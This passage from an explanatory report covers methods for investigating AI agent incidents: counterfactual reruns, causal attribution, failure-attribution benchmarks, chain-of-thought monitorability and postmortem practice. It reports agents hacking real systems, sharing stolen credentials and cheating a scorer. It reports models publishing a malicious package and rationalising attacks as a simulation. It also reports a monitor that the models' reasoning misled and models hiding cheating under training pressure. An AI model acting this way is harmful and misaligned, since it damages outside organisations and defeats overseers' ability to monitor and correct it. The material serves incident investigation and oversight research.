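The figure of 0.74 describes what the agents tend to do. An investigator also wants to know whether, in the run where the agents deleted the table, they would have spared it if the warning had survived. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the chance that they would have spared it the "probability of necessity". Reruns can't measure this probability directly, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the warning, but they do set limits on it.

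The agents delete the table in 92% of runs with the shortened report. Some of those runs would have ended in deletion even with the warning. Their share of all runs can't exceed 18%, because that is how often deletion happens with the warning restored. In at least 92% − 18% = 74% of all runs, then, the shortening made the difference. The actual run belongs to the 92% that ended in deletion, so

probability of necessity ≥ (0.92 − 0.18) / 0.92 ≈ 0.80.

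The table survives in 82% of runs with the warning, so by a similar argument the probability is at most 0.82 / 0.92, or about 0.89. If restoring the warning never causes a deletion, the probability equals the lower bound.

This calculation rests on four assumptions:

- the reruns start from the state P was really in, with the same model and settings
- the two sets of reruns differ only in the warning
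- the original run was an ordinary draw from the same distribution, so that nothing about it made deletion unusually likely or unlikely
- 92% and 18% are the true rates.

The last is certainly not quite true with 50 reruns each. Sampling error means the lower bound itself could be anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.89.

A high probability of necessity doesn't make the shortening the only cause, because these probabilities need not add up to 1 across causes. E's permission to delete tables was also necessary, since `orders` would have survived every time without it.

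### Searching every step

The reruns above started from a suspicion about the summary. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a program by Jaineet Shah that searches a run when nobody suspects a particular step. For each step, the program keeps the earlier steps unchanged, has the model make that decision again from the same input, and continues the run many times to see how often the harm recurs.

Redrawing one step also redraws everything after it, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose P chose a name for a file before the compaction. Redrawing that choice would also produce new summaries, some of which would keep the warning, so the file name would seem to have affected the deletion. To avoid this, Shah identifies the latest step at which a new draw still makes a statistically clear difference, which he calls the point of commitment.

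In the database incident, redrawing P's order from the shortened report saves the table in 4 of 50 reruns. If E always carries out the order, the rule selects P's order. If redrawing the compaction saves the table in 30 of 50 reruns, the compaction clearly matters more, but the rule still selects P's order because it comes later. The result can also depend on the number of reruns. If E refuses such an order once in 100 times, 50 reruns will not establish this, but 1,000 probably will, and the rule will then select E's command.

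The rule is therefore better at finding the last real chance to avoid the harm than at finding the step most worth repairing. An investigator should look at the effects of all the steps, which the program also reports. Shah has tested the method only on small artificial models whose causes he had planted. It found the right step in a three-step example, but that doesn't show it would work on a run with hundreds of messages.

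### Two messages that are each enough

Removing one thing at a time fails when something else would have produced the same harm. Suppose P's input also included a note from shared memory telling it to delete `orders`. The investigator tests all four combinations, again with invented numbers:

| Summary calls `orders` unused | Memory note says to delete it | `orders` deleted |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 47 of 50 |
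| no | yes | 46 of 50 |
| yes | no | 46 of 50 |
| no | no | 3 of 50 |

Removing either message alone changes almost nothing, so tests of single messages would clear both. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, that handles such cases. It still asks whether the outcome would have been different, but lets the investigator hold other facts fixed while asking. In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of events caused an outcome if three conditions are met:

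1. The events and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing those events would have prevented the outcome, perhaps with some other facts held as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

By this test, the two messages together caused the deletion, and each was part of the cause. Earlier versions of the test count each message as a cause by itself, because they also let the investigator set other facts, within limits, to values they didn't actually have. For example, if the investigator supposes that there was no memory note, then whether the deletion happens depends on the summary.

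Holding facts fixed is especially useful when one message takes effect before another that would have had the same result. Suppose E deletes `orders` on P's instruction, and a second agent's identical instruction arrives a minute later. Without P's instruction, E would have acted on the second one, so by the simple test P's instruction made no difference. But E never acted on the second instruction. If the investigator holds that fact fixed, the deletion would not have happened without P's instruction, which therefore counts as the cause, as common sense suggests.

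The account assumes that the circumstances fully determine the outcome. For this to hold for agents, the circumstances must include the random draws in each model call, which an investigator can rarely restore. Without those draws, reruns give probabilities for claims that the account treats as true or false.

*Causal Agent Replay* offers a numerical answer, the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It adds the suspected steps one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each addition raises the chance of harm. In Shah's test, the harm required two steps to go wrong together, and they received 0.44 and 0.45. The same calculation for the table above gives each message

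½ × [(0.92 − 0.06) + (0.94 − 0.92)] = 0.44.

The scores are practically the same whether the harm needs both faults or either one alone is enough to cause it. An engineer can fix either fault in the first case but has to fix both in the second. An investigator should therefore publish the rates for all the combinations of faults, because the scores don't show which case applies.

### Hundreds of agents and many small influences

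When hundreds of agents do similar things, stopping almost any one of them may not prevent the harm. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. Suppose each had an independent 1% chance of breaking in. The probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.91%. Removing one agent would lower this by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Even if OpenAI had stopped 630 of them, there would still have been about a 50% chance that at least one of the other 70 broke in.

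Under the Halpern-Pearl account, the cause is still the agent that first got in, because the investigator can hold fixed that no other agent had done so yet. This correctly describes what happened, but it is of little use for prevention if another agent would have got in within hours. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure that reflects this, called the degree of responsibility. An event's degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on that event. If 20 agents had each posted the same stolen token, and one posting was enough to cause the harm, each posting would have a degree of 1/20.

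The July agents shared credentials, methods and mistaken ideas about the scorer, so they were not independent. Testing those shared conditions would be more useful than testing individual agents. An investigator could rerun the whole group without the posted tokens, or after telling every agent that no scorer would read its transcript. This would have to be a new experiment with many agents, probably using a different model because OpenAI has deactivated the research model.

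Many messages that each have a small effect can also cause harm together. Suppose 30 messages raise the chance of a harmful action from 20% to 80%, by two percentage points each. To detect the effect of one message with 80% reliability, an investigator would need about 6,500 reruns with it and as many without. Removing all 30 at once would show a clear effect in a few dozen reruns. The investigator could then remove half of them, then a quarter, to see whether the effect is concentrated in some of the messages.

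Suppose an agent receives 30 messages favouring an action and acts if there are at least 20. Removing any 11 would prevent the action, so under Halpern's 2015 definition, each of the roughly 54.6 million possible sets of 11 messages is a cause. Under the older versions of the definition, each message is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1/11. Neither answer is wrong, but an incident report would be easier to use if it described the 30 messages as one accumulating influence.

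Real runs often contain more than one error. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found at least one error in 97.3% of failed runs, and some had five or more. Errors made up 17.4% of the spans in failed runs and 6.3% in successful ones, so an error in a failed run's transcript did not necessarily cause the failure.

### Finding the step by reading

Most research on the decisive step relies on reading transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent from there, and the other found three.

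Who&When established the usual test in 2025. An AI judge reads the log of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step, and researchers compare its answer with a human label. The paper tested three methods. "All at once" gives the judge the whole log, "step by step" reveals the log gradually until the judge reports an error, and "binary search" repeatedly asks the judge which half of the remaining log contains the error. According to Chen and colleagues, judges using the "all at once" method named the right agent in 51% to 54% of cases and the right step in about 13%.

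Zhu and colleagues reran the three methods with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without giving it the correct answers to the tasks. The table shows how often each method found the right step. Who&When contains 126 runs by automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 by a team that people designed.

| Method | Automatically assembled teams | Hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 15.1% | 4.6% |
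| All at once | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| Step by step | 14.0% | 7.5% |
| Binary search | 15.6% | 6.3% |
| StepFinder | 29.6% | 23.0% |

On the first group, the judges did no better than chance.

Zhu and colleagues trained StepFinder, a small model, for this task on about 4,200 failed runs that a language model had written. It converts each step into numbers that represent its meaning, looks for unusual changes along the run, and scores every step. They also made it favor early steps, reasoning that later anomalies often result from earlier mistakes. Without that preference, accuracy falls by about three percentage points in both groups. The preference suits a benchmark that defines the decisive step as the earliest error, but it could mislead an investigator whose incident began late in a long run.

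On TraceElephant, where the judge also sees each agent's input, the best reading method found the right step 30% of the time. Chen and colleagues then let an AI tool test its own guesses. It proposed up to three candidate steps, replayed the run to each one, changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected error, and checked the next three steps. This raised accuracy to 33% for identifying the step and from 66% to 67% for identifying the agent.

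The improvement is small, and the test doesn't match the definition it is meant to support. Failure is inevitable only if every continuation fails, but the tool ran each continuation for a short window and never to the end of the task. Chen and colleagues chose the short window because many runs failed even after a correction, and because longer continuations add unrelated variation. They say they tested only whether a step was locally responsible.

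*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures. Its model assesses each step using the steps around it and the role of the agent that took it. On 790 runs from the TracerTraj collection, it identified the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, these figures fell to 45.7% and 20.1%. The model was more useful for assisting DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, which found the right step in Who&When 22.3% of the time alone and 43.5% of the time with ASCon's predictions.

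Much of the drop probably comes from differences in how researchers made the two collections. Experts labelled Who&When by hand, whereas *AgenTracer* labelled TracerTraj automatically, by replaying runs with changes and inserting faults. A model trained on one collection may learn patterns that come from how that collection was made, as well as how agents fail.

A great advantage of inserting faults is that the researchers know where the error is. *Who&When Pro* produced 12,326 failed runs by replaying successful runs exactly up to some point, injecting an error, and letting them continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the runs in which the injected error turned success into failure. This is much better evidence than an opinion about a transcript, but a run can also fail by chance after the injection. A control group that continued from the same point without an error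 would show how often that happens.

Such controls are still needed when labels are counted over many runs. In a safety test that Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed, 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent through responses from outside services, but 84.6% of the test's labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the high share isn't evidence of a particular weakness. After adjustment, the data showed no clear difference between services and local files.

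### How reliable the human labels are

An accuracy of 30% means that a method agrees with human labels 30% of the time, which is informative only if the labels are right. In the first round of labelling for TraceElephant, the annotators' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then discussed the difficult cases until everyone agreed, which can correct oversights but can also hide real disagreement.

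Other experts have agreed much less. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one specialist. In one example, an annotator expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted writing code first. The researchers conclude that a failure often has several reasonable attributions. That seems right, although some of the steps marked by one specialist may be mistakes, and letting people mark any number of steps gives them more room to disagree.

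A narrower question helps annotators agree. Luan and colleagues asked three annotators for the earliest step that the trace clearly supported and that someone could act on. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of the 536 failed runs from their replay experiments, and at least two did in 95.9%. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports agreement of 0.929 on the same kind of scale for broad categories of failure in software tasks. People seem to agree more easily on the kind of failure than on the exact step where it occurred.

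Even when annotators agree on which step was decisive, that step may not have caused the failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares annotators' labels with what happens when failed runs continue from recorded points. A human annotator and an AI annotator chose exactly the same answer in 15 of 30 failed runs. The researchers tested 10 of the human labels. At 5 of them, the measured value of the run did not drop, so the step labeled decisive seems not to have harmed the run.

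Two AI judges based on GPT-6 in that study almost always reported an error in failed runs, but they also reported one in 8 of 10 successful runs that the researchers had included as a check. An investigator who uses an AI judge should also give it some successful runs, because a judge biased toward finding errors may report one in any run.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points to a more systematic error, in which people often label a step as decisive when a wrong belief had already entered a plan or a list of facts at an earlier step. In the database incident, a reader making this error would choose P's order because the mistake becomes visible there, although the false description of `orders` was already in the summary.

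### Did the repair work, or was it luck?

Variation between runs also makes fixes hard to judge. In the invented reruns, P spared `orders` in 4 of 50 runs with nothing changed. At that rate, an engineer who applied a useless fix and reran the incident three times would see P spare `orders` at least once about 22% of the time (1 − 0.92³).

Luan and colleagues tested how far this problem affects existing repair methods by trying six ways of repairing the same 536 runs. Three methods restarted the whole task and had up to three attempts. The other three replayed the recorded run to a chosen step and continued from there once.

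| Method | Attempts | Runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart without guidance | up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Restart after asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer | up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Restart with advice from a separate critic | up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Continue from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Continue from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Continue from a suspicious step, with advice about the fault | 1 | 20.1% |

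Advice from reflection or a critic did no better than trying again without guidance, which suggests that most of those repairs were due to luck. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years, but they could not extract the weather records. After an unguided restart, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, and acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns. The evaluator counted this as a repair, although the agents still did not have the records.

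The suspicious-step method did much better with only one attempt. Luck alone can't easily explain that, because continuing from a random step also gave the run another chance to succeed. However, the suspicious-step method differed in both where it restarted and what advice it gave, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Continuing runs from the same suspicious steps without advice would show how much the advice contributed. About four in five runs still failed with this method.

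### Cause and blame

A step can cause harm without being anyone's fault. R's report was necessary for the deletion, because P would not have known about either table without it. But R reported accurately and asked for a check. Blame depends on what an agent or person should have done, given their role and what they could have known.

The TraceElephant definition mixes the question of what caused a failure with the question of which component failed in its duty. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to check facts misses the error, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the checker. This makes sense as a judgment about duty, but it is incomplete as a statement about causes, because correcting the invented fact would also have prevented the failure. In the database incident, nobody had the job of checking P's orders. If the company had given E that job, the same harm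 would have received a different label.

Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, averaging an agent's degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible. By that standard, P deserves little blame for ignoring the warning, because nothing in its input suggested there had been one. One could still criticise P for treating "unused" as enough reason to delete a table.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The agents may not have been negligent, because information can be in a transcript without being in the input of the agent that needed it, as happened with R's warning.

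Sometimes no agent is at fault. The same study found that in almost half the runs in one part of a benchmark, the harness produced the final answer after the agents had stopped. A judge that must always name an agent might then blame the web-search agent for an error returned by the model's provider. For the missing table, the possible answers should include the harness and its instruction to summarize only what P needed to continue.

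## Whether messages and reasoning show why an agent acted

Investigators who know which step caused the harm may still not know why the agent took it. The agent's own writing can mislead even the company that built the model. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning, and Anthropic inferred that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

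### Causes, reasons and explanations

At least four things could explain why P ordered the deletion in the database incident. The case is invented, including P's words.

| Kind of answer | Example | Where an investigator finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | R's warning was missing from P's input | reruns with the warning restored |
| Reason stated beforehand | "R found both tables unused, so they can go" | P's chain of thought |
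| Reason given to another agent | "Please drop the tables R found unused" | P's message to E |
| Explanation given afterwards | "I wanted to reduce storage costs" | P's answer to an investigator |

A cause need not appear in anything the agent wrote. P could not have mentioned a warning that its input no longer contained.

When one agent gives another a reason, it is often trying to get the other to do something. In July, an agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment that would probably prevent it from completing its own task, then tried to put it off. Another agent pressed it to go ahead, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would help hundreds of others. In its reasoning, KAM1196A partly accepted this but also wrote that its gut was against giving up its remaining budget and that fairness favoured keeping its word. The messages alone would have shown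 the argument but not how KAM1196A weighed it. Wijk and colleagues pieced the exchange together from fragments and did not confirm that the experiment took place.

An explanation given afterwards comes from a new model call, whose input includes the question and perhaps news of the damage. The model can reread the transcript but has no access to the computation that produced the order. P's answer about storage costs might be true, or just a plausible guess about why an agent in P's position would give that order.

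### The premises behind an inferred motive

Suppose an investigator reads P's chain of thought and concludes that P ordered the deletion because R had found the tables unused. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The record contains what the model wrote before it acted.
2. The investigator understands the text correctly.
3. The stated reason made a difference to the action.
4. The text leaves out nothing else that mattered much.

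If P would have ordered the deletion no matter what R reported, the stated reason made no difference. If P was also following an instruction to save space, the stated reason was genuine but incomplete.

Vispute and Kadam suggest comparing an agent's stated intentions with its actions, which is an easy but partial check. For example, an agent that writes that it will rule out a DNS fault should then run some DNS checks. A mismatch is a good reason to distrust the agent's account, but a match is weaker evidence in its favor, because an agent can do what it said for some other reason.

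### When the provider withholds the reasoning

The first premise often fails because the investigator never gets the original text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal activity, its raw reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that a user sees. They warn that a summary may drop hedges, changes of direction and self-corrections, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The worry is reasonable, but their experiments covered only the first two levels, so they did not test summaries.

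In the database incident, P might have written, "My notes don't say how R checked, but I'll assume it's fine." A provider could summarize this as "Decided to remove two unused tables." An investigator with only the summary would not know that P had noticed a gap in the evidence.

Providers have reasons to withhold a model's raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention that competitors could train their own models on it and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. They propose giving qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning, along with enough detail about the model's design to tell whether the model can also reason without writing its reasoning down.

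An investigator who has only a summary of an agent's reasoning, or none of it, can still use the model inputs, messages, tool calls and results. If the model is still available, the investigator can also rerun it, which could show that P's order depended on the missing warning even without P's original reasoning.

Some facts appear only in the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues searched their transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, and none of them told a human. In a log of tool calls, these agents would look the same as agents that never considered it. Without the raw reasoning, an investigator should report what the action depended on and usually draw no conclusion about the motive.

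### Messages that investigators could not decode

Complete text can still be hard to understand. The first message on the main July board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The agent was asking for ideas because its target program discarded the output it needed, so nothing "consumed" that output. Wijk and colleagues thought the message would be hard to follow without more context, but other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. The researchers suggest that the agents already shared some context because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

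The researchers worked out much of the agents' vocabulary. For example, a "poisoned" agent was one that had seen its flag in a way it thought would disqualify it. "Oracle" probably meant the information that an experiment would produce. The researchers never learned what one agent meant when it asked another to find a way to "bind" a "forge". They marked doubtful parts of their paraphrases and left out one passage of reasoning because a paraphrase would have looked more precise than their understanding.

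A recipient's response is often the best evidence of what a message meant. One agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner from an account it had no right to use. Another agent considered this social engineering and posted a veto, and the first noted in its reasoning that it must not send the email. Both agents treated "VETO" as a prohibition, at least in that exchange. Another copy of the same model might also help decode the jargon, but it could share the original agent's mistakes.

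The AI analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading, which also affects their interpretations. One agent considered loading code a different way because it would look less suspicious. An AI analyst argued that the agent was worried about a program that rejected malicious-looking content, not about a person. The analyst may be right, but its tendency to side with the agent makes it a poor judge of what the agent meant, so a person should read the surrounding text.

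Even ordinary technical reasoning can persuade a reader when it is wrong. Li and colleagues had a panel of three OpenAI models judge another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. They gave the panel the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The panel's exact accuracy was 42%, while answering "correct" every time would have scored 53%. In one case, all three models accepted an explanation of a flaw that human reviewers rejected as technically impossible. The panel was judging whether the reasoning was sound, not why the model acted, but an investigator who relies on AI readers faces a similar risk.

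### What experiments with hints show

Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning omits something that influenced its answer by asking the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In Anthropic's 2025 study of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 both often failed to mention what had driven their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites acknowledgement rates as low as 25% from that study. The paper also reports a keyword search on open-weight models, which found the hint acknowledged in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. An investigator who has an agent's messages but not its reasoning may therefore miss many influences. The 87.5% figure probably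 overstates honesty, since a keyword search can also count cases where a model mentions a hint only to dismiss it.

These percentages do not apply directly to an incident. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) links the result to where and how the cue reaches the model. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which faithfulness (how well the reasoning reflects what produced the answer) also depended on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A warning in a tool result might therefore leave a different trace from the same warning in a message.

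Hint experiments test whether the written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. Researchers have to change the reasoning to find out whether the answer depends on it. *Lie to Me* describes tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model may not have relied on that step, although it could also have corrected the mistake silently.

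Li and colleagues also showed that a monitor can succeed without revealing whether the reasoning is faithful. Their monitor correctly separated answers that an authority's suggestion had changed from those it had not. But a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the result was no evidence that the reasoning had helped.

### Reasoning that a task requires

The main reply to the hint experiments is that the model has little need to write anything down in them, because it can simply adopt answer B. If a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model has to write them out and use them later, so the text is part of the computation. Li and colleagues credit Emmons and colleagues with this distinction between reasoning as rationalisation and reasoning as computation. In their 2025 experiments, Emmons and colleagues made the harmful behaviour hard enough to require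 written reasoning, and the models then revealed what they were doing. The models could learn to hide it, but only with considerable help.

The July transcripts give this reply some support. The agents pursued difficult projects for days and often wrote openly that they were cheating. Many wanted to falsify their tool results, but Wijk and colleagues searched for evidence that agents manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. The researchers were unsure why, but mention that the agents may have learned not to worry about it, because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought.

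However, a hard task may require an agent to write down its method but not its motive. For example, an agent may need to write out many steps to break into a server, but it can choose the server without explaining why. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also argues, as its title indicates, that monitoring can fail even when a task requires written reasoning.

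Newer models may also need less written reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, and that the model can do many more tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible and informative. Results from 2025 models may therefore no longer apply, and an investigator should find out whether the model involved needed to write out its reasoning for that task.

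### A model that kept calling the internet a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) re-examined the three disclosed incidents and added a fourth. In each, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model mostly called all this a simulation. At one point it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but at the next step it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

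Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without its surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly judged about 1% to be signs of a real system, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address whether the rest were real.

This is good evidence that context changed how the model read the same results. It is weaker evidence of bias, because the copies were asked a direct question and did not have the instruction that ruled out internet access. That instruction gave some reason to expect a simulation. But Mythos 5 kept to the idea despite much contrary evidence and never tested it systematically, so Anthropic's charge of biased reasoning still seems fair.

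### What changed the models' behaviour

Anthropic also took points in the original transcripts, edited what the models had just read, and reran the models from there. The table shows how often they went ahead.

| Model | Edit | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the package | none | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | clues that the internet was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | a plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
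| Opus 4.7, facing a real company's website | none | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | a record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | a notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | an operator's message prohibiting access | 0% |

With the clues, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it acted the same way. This supports the conclusion that the model was reckless, because it went ahead despite recognising that it might do real harm. It doesn't show that the model knew all along that its targets were real. The plain statement did stop the model, which suggests it was not indifferent to whether they were real. Anthropic's July explanation was therefore too simple, but not entirely wrong.

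Opus 4.7 wrote openly that its target was a real company, which had nearly the same name as the fictional one. Anthropic concludes that the model's actions seemed to depend on a belief that it had permission. The reruns fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that obeys prohibitions and otherwise doesn't think about permission. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the model's reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time in reruns of key moments.

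A third model, an internal research model, stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the company's name was fictional, so recognising a real company made a difference but was usually not enough. Someone who had only the original transcript might overestimate how reliably the model stops when it realises that a target is real.

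The reruns also revealed an influence that Mythos 5 did not give as a reason. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when three more turns of the model's own activity followed it. Anthropic suspects that the model carried on partly because it was already doing so.

All these tests began partway through a transcript, and in the longer ones another Claude model simulated the tool results. The tests are better evidence of what changed the models' behaviour at those points than of how often the models would attack from a fresh start.

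### Asking the model and looking inside it

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions could affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they could in up to 88% of answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and to almost zero after the first compaction. It rose to about 40% after the second, then settled near 30%. The answer an investigator got would therefore have depended heavily on when they asked.

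The wording of the question also affected the model's answers. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to the ordinary question, and in 27% when told that operators would not read its reply. This suggests that it adjusted its answers to the audience, but does not show which answer was closer to what it believed. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it went back to saying it was certain the environment was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back.

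Confessions need the same caution. The internal research model at least partly admitted to bias in every answer, but the question had already described the model's uneven treatment of the evidence and asked whether this was biased. A model that tends to agree with its questioner might have admitted it anyway.

To get evidence that did not depend on the models' own accounts, Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. The descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence of hidden doubt. Descriptions that seemed to show the model rationalising are even harder to interpret, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and they may simply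 describe that text.

The assessment supports claims about what changed the models' actions better than claims about what the models privately believed. Anthropic was also judging its own models, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

In its test of a monitoring system, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning's talk of a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But the monitor probably would not have caught the internal research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm in its reasoning. An investigator should therefore first judge the actions without the agent's reasoning, then read the reasoning and note which judgements it changes.

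## What postmortems of distributed systems teach

Engineers reconstructed computer failures long before AI agents existed. After a serious outage, they usually write a postmortem, a report on what failed, how they responded and what they will change. Many postmortems concern distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network. The engineers who write them are used to failures that no single log records in full, and to alarms from programs other than the faulty one.

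### The parts of a postmortem

Google's influential handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends deciding in advance which incidents need a postmortem, such as those in which users lose data. Postmortem formats differ, but most cover the same five things.

| Part | What it records | For the missing table |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | what happened and when, including the response | report at 09:14, compaction at 09:31, deletions at 09:32, billing error at 10:00 |
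| Impact | who suffered, how badly and for how long | no billing until the company restored `orders` |
| Detection | how and when people noticed | the billing error, 28 minutes after the deletion |
| Contributing factors | conditions that together made the incident possible | the summary lost the warning, P took "unused" as grounds for deletion, E could delete a live table without approval |
| Actions | changes, each with an owner and a deadline | E's tool refuses to delete a table that a scheduled job uses |

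Detection is easy to neglect. Nothing at this company checked for wrongly deleted tables, so how long a deletion went unnoticed depended only on when the billing job ran. If it had run once a quarter, the logs might have been gone before anyone looked for them.

### One root cause or several conditions

Many postmortem templates have a section for the root cause, the fault that set off everything else. People often look for it by repeatedly asking why. Billing failed because E had deleted the table, E deleted it because P said so, P said so because of the summary, and the summary left out the warning because of the instruction for writing summaries. Someone wrote that instruction for a reason too. The chain has no clear stopping point, so people tend to stop at something they know how to fix.

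Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that blaming an accident on a root cause is "fundamentally wrong". Complex systems have many defences, so one small fault usually does no harm. An accident happens only when several faults coincide, each necessary and none enough by itself. Such systems always contain hidden faults, so a fault that investigators find after an accident may have been there for years.

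It seems sensible for a postmortem to list only conditions that someone could have changed, starting with those that would cause other incidents as well. The full list of necessary conditions never ends, since it includes even the company's decision to have a database, and a postmortem with thirty factors may lead to no repairs.

Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to look for causes beyond the pilot's actions. As Ezell and colleagues describe it, it sorts causes into unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Their own framework for agents borrows from methods of this kind, but it uses system, contextual and cognitive factors, none of which obviously covers a decision by staff to let a test continue after an alert, so an investigation at an AI company also needs a category for supervision.

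### Hindsight and blame

Once people know how something ended, they overestimate how foreseeable it was, which is called hindsight bias. Knowing the outcome also changes how they judge the people involved. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury in the description from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

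When the harness compacted P's history, R's warning was half a sentence in item 87 of 212. It looks impossible to miss only to someone who knows that `orders` is gone. Likewise, to judge fairly the decision to continue the run after the June 27 alert at OpenAI, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts from hacking tests had turned out to be harmless. Even so, the responders had found a good deal more than an ordinary false alarm.

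Many companies write blameless postmortems, which describe what people did and what they knew at the time, and nobody is punished for an honest mistake. John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy argued in 2012 that engineers who expect punishment will hold back the details needed to understand the failure. Training can produce a similar effect in models, whether or not anything like fear is involved. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour.

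But a blameless review can hide responsibility. Even when it is true that "the process allowed it", someone chose the process and may have ignored complaints about it. In an AI incident, people can also blame the model. Mitchell, a critic quoted by Scientific American, objects to descriptions of agents "going rogue" because they can obscure people's decisions to build agents to find exploits and then put those agents in flawed or permissive environments. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, stresses that the agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised.

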